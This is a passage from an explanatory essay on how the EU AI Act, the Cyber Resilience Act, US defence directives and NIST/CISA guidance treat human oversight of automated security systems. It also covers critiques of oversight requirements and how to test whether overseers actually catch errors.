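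These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in critical infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

Even then, Article 14 will probably not cover most automated security decisions. An AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk if it is a "safety component", but components intended solely for cybersecurity shouldn't count, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*. Article 14 can therefore apply to an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a data centre, but probably not to software that disconnects the centre's servers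 during an attack.

It isn't entirely clear which security tools count as safety components. Suppose a water company's security agent can isolate the computers that control its pumps. The recital suggests that the agent isn't a safety component, because its only purpose is cybersecurity. But a mistake could cut off the water supply, and the amended definition includes components whose failure endangers people's health and safety.

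The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to draft guidelines, lists cybersecurity monitoring for energy grids as outside the high-risk category. But the tool in that example only alerts staff and runs separately from the systems that control the grid, so the example doesn't settle whether an agent that can disconnect those systems is high-risk.

Where Article 14 does apply, it requires oversight to be effective but sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch. The duty to make people aware of automation bias seems particularly weak, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions can't prevent that bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for focusing on providers and giving too little attention to design and context as causes of the bias, and discusses how hard the duty would be to enforce.

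An inspector can easily confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether people would use it well takes an experiment. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) is about this problem. A provider could, for example, plant 50 mistakes among a system's normal decisions. If the overseers caught 30 of them, their true success rate would probably be between 45% and 75%. The provider would also need to count the correct decisions the overseers overturned, because otherwise people who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

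### Updates that people can refuse

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 deals with overrides of security software more directly. Its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027 and cover most products with digital elements. Where automatic security updates are applicable, manufacturers must switch them on by default, give users a clear and easy way to opt out, and let them postpone updates temporarily.

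This fits the evidence on patching fairly well. The Act also requires manufacturers to separate security updates from new features where technically feasible, which might prevent some of the bad experiences that led people in Vaniea and colleagues' study to refuse later updates.

An opt-out can last indefinitely, though. A user like Nicole, who wrongly believed her laptop was updating itself, could make the same mistake with a product that complies with the Act. A manufacturer could reduce the risk by reminding users every month that updates are off.

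The Act's rules on automatic updates don't apply to products whose users wouldn't reasonably expect such updates, including products for professional networks. Its recitals particularly mention industrial sites, where an update could interrupt operations. Many administrators who delay patches for weeks will therefore be doing something the Act allows.

### Weapons policy and official guidance

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a human in the loop to approve every strike, though people often think it does. It also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities, so it neither requires a person to approve what a military network's defence software does nor permits the software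 to act alone.

Dotterrer and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute write that other US policy hasn't filled that gap. They say recent executive orders encouraged the use of AI in cybersecurity without creating new policies, laws or authorities for AI in cyber operations. Most existing rules assume that a person makes the decisions. But Dotterrer and colleagues don't conclude that a person must always approve an action, and they cite research suggesting that AI can sometimes follow the principles of the law of armed conflict without a human in the loop and may avoid some of the errors people make under stress.

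Civilian guidance in the United States is mostly voluntary and general. In its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), NIST (the US standards agency) asks organisations to define and document human oversight and to have ways of switching off AI systems that don't perform as intended. In December 2025, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and partner agencies in other countries published principles for AI in industrial systems. The agencies recommend oversight and failsafe mechanisms, and want operators to include AI in their incident response plans.

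A plant operator could follow all this advice and still not know whether anyone would answer an alarm on a Sunday night. Kang and colleagues similarly argue that none of the frameworks they reviewed, including several from NIST, establishes whether a qualified person could have intervened in time for a particular action. They designed their scheme to fill this gap, so they had a reason to emphasise it, but a response-time drill would be cheap to add to any of these frameworks.

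### Rules that assume oversight works

In 2022 Ben Green of the University of Michigan published the best-known criticism of such rules, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. People accept wrong advice, and they often make the result worse when they overrule an algorithm.

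Green's second objection is that the policies can do harm even if the overseers don't. A promise of human oversight makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, so an agency may adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch it.

He wanted "institutional oversight", in which agencies would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

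Later writers have tended to accept much of the evidence and ask what would make oversight effective. The legal scholar Johann Laux proposed in 2023 that institutions should treat overseers with some distrust, for example by having several people decide together and limiting how long they serve. Sarah Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024 that an effective overseer needs enough power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. An exhausted analyst at 3 a.m. may have the power and suitable intentions but lack the information and self-control.

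Green's argument doesn't fully apply to security. He wrote about governments making decisions about people, where the public has a strong claim to be consulted. A company can hardly hold a public review of its firewall rules, and publishing them could help attackers. Security teams also can't always wait for evidence, because an organisation under attack has to decide immediately whether its analysts may release machines.

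But his demand for evidence applies well to security teams, and they can meet some of it more easily than a court can. Nobody can release a dangerous defendant to test whether a judge notices, but a security team can stage a harmless intrusion on a Sunday night, let the software respond, and have a colleague phone the help desk pretending to be a locked-out doctor.
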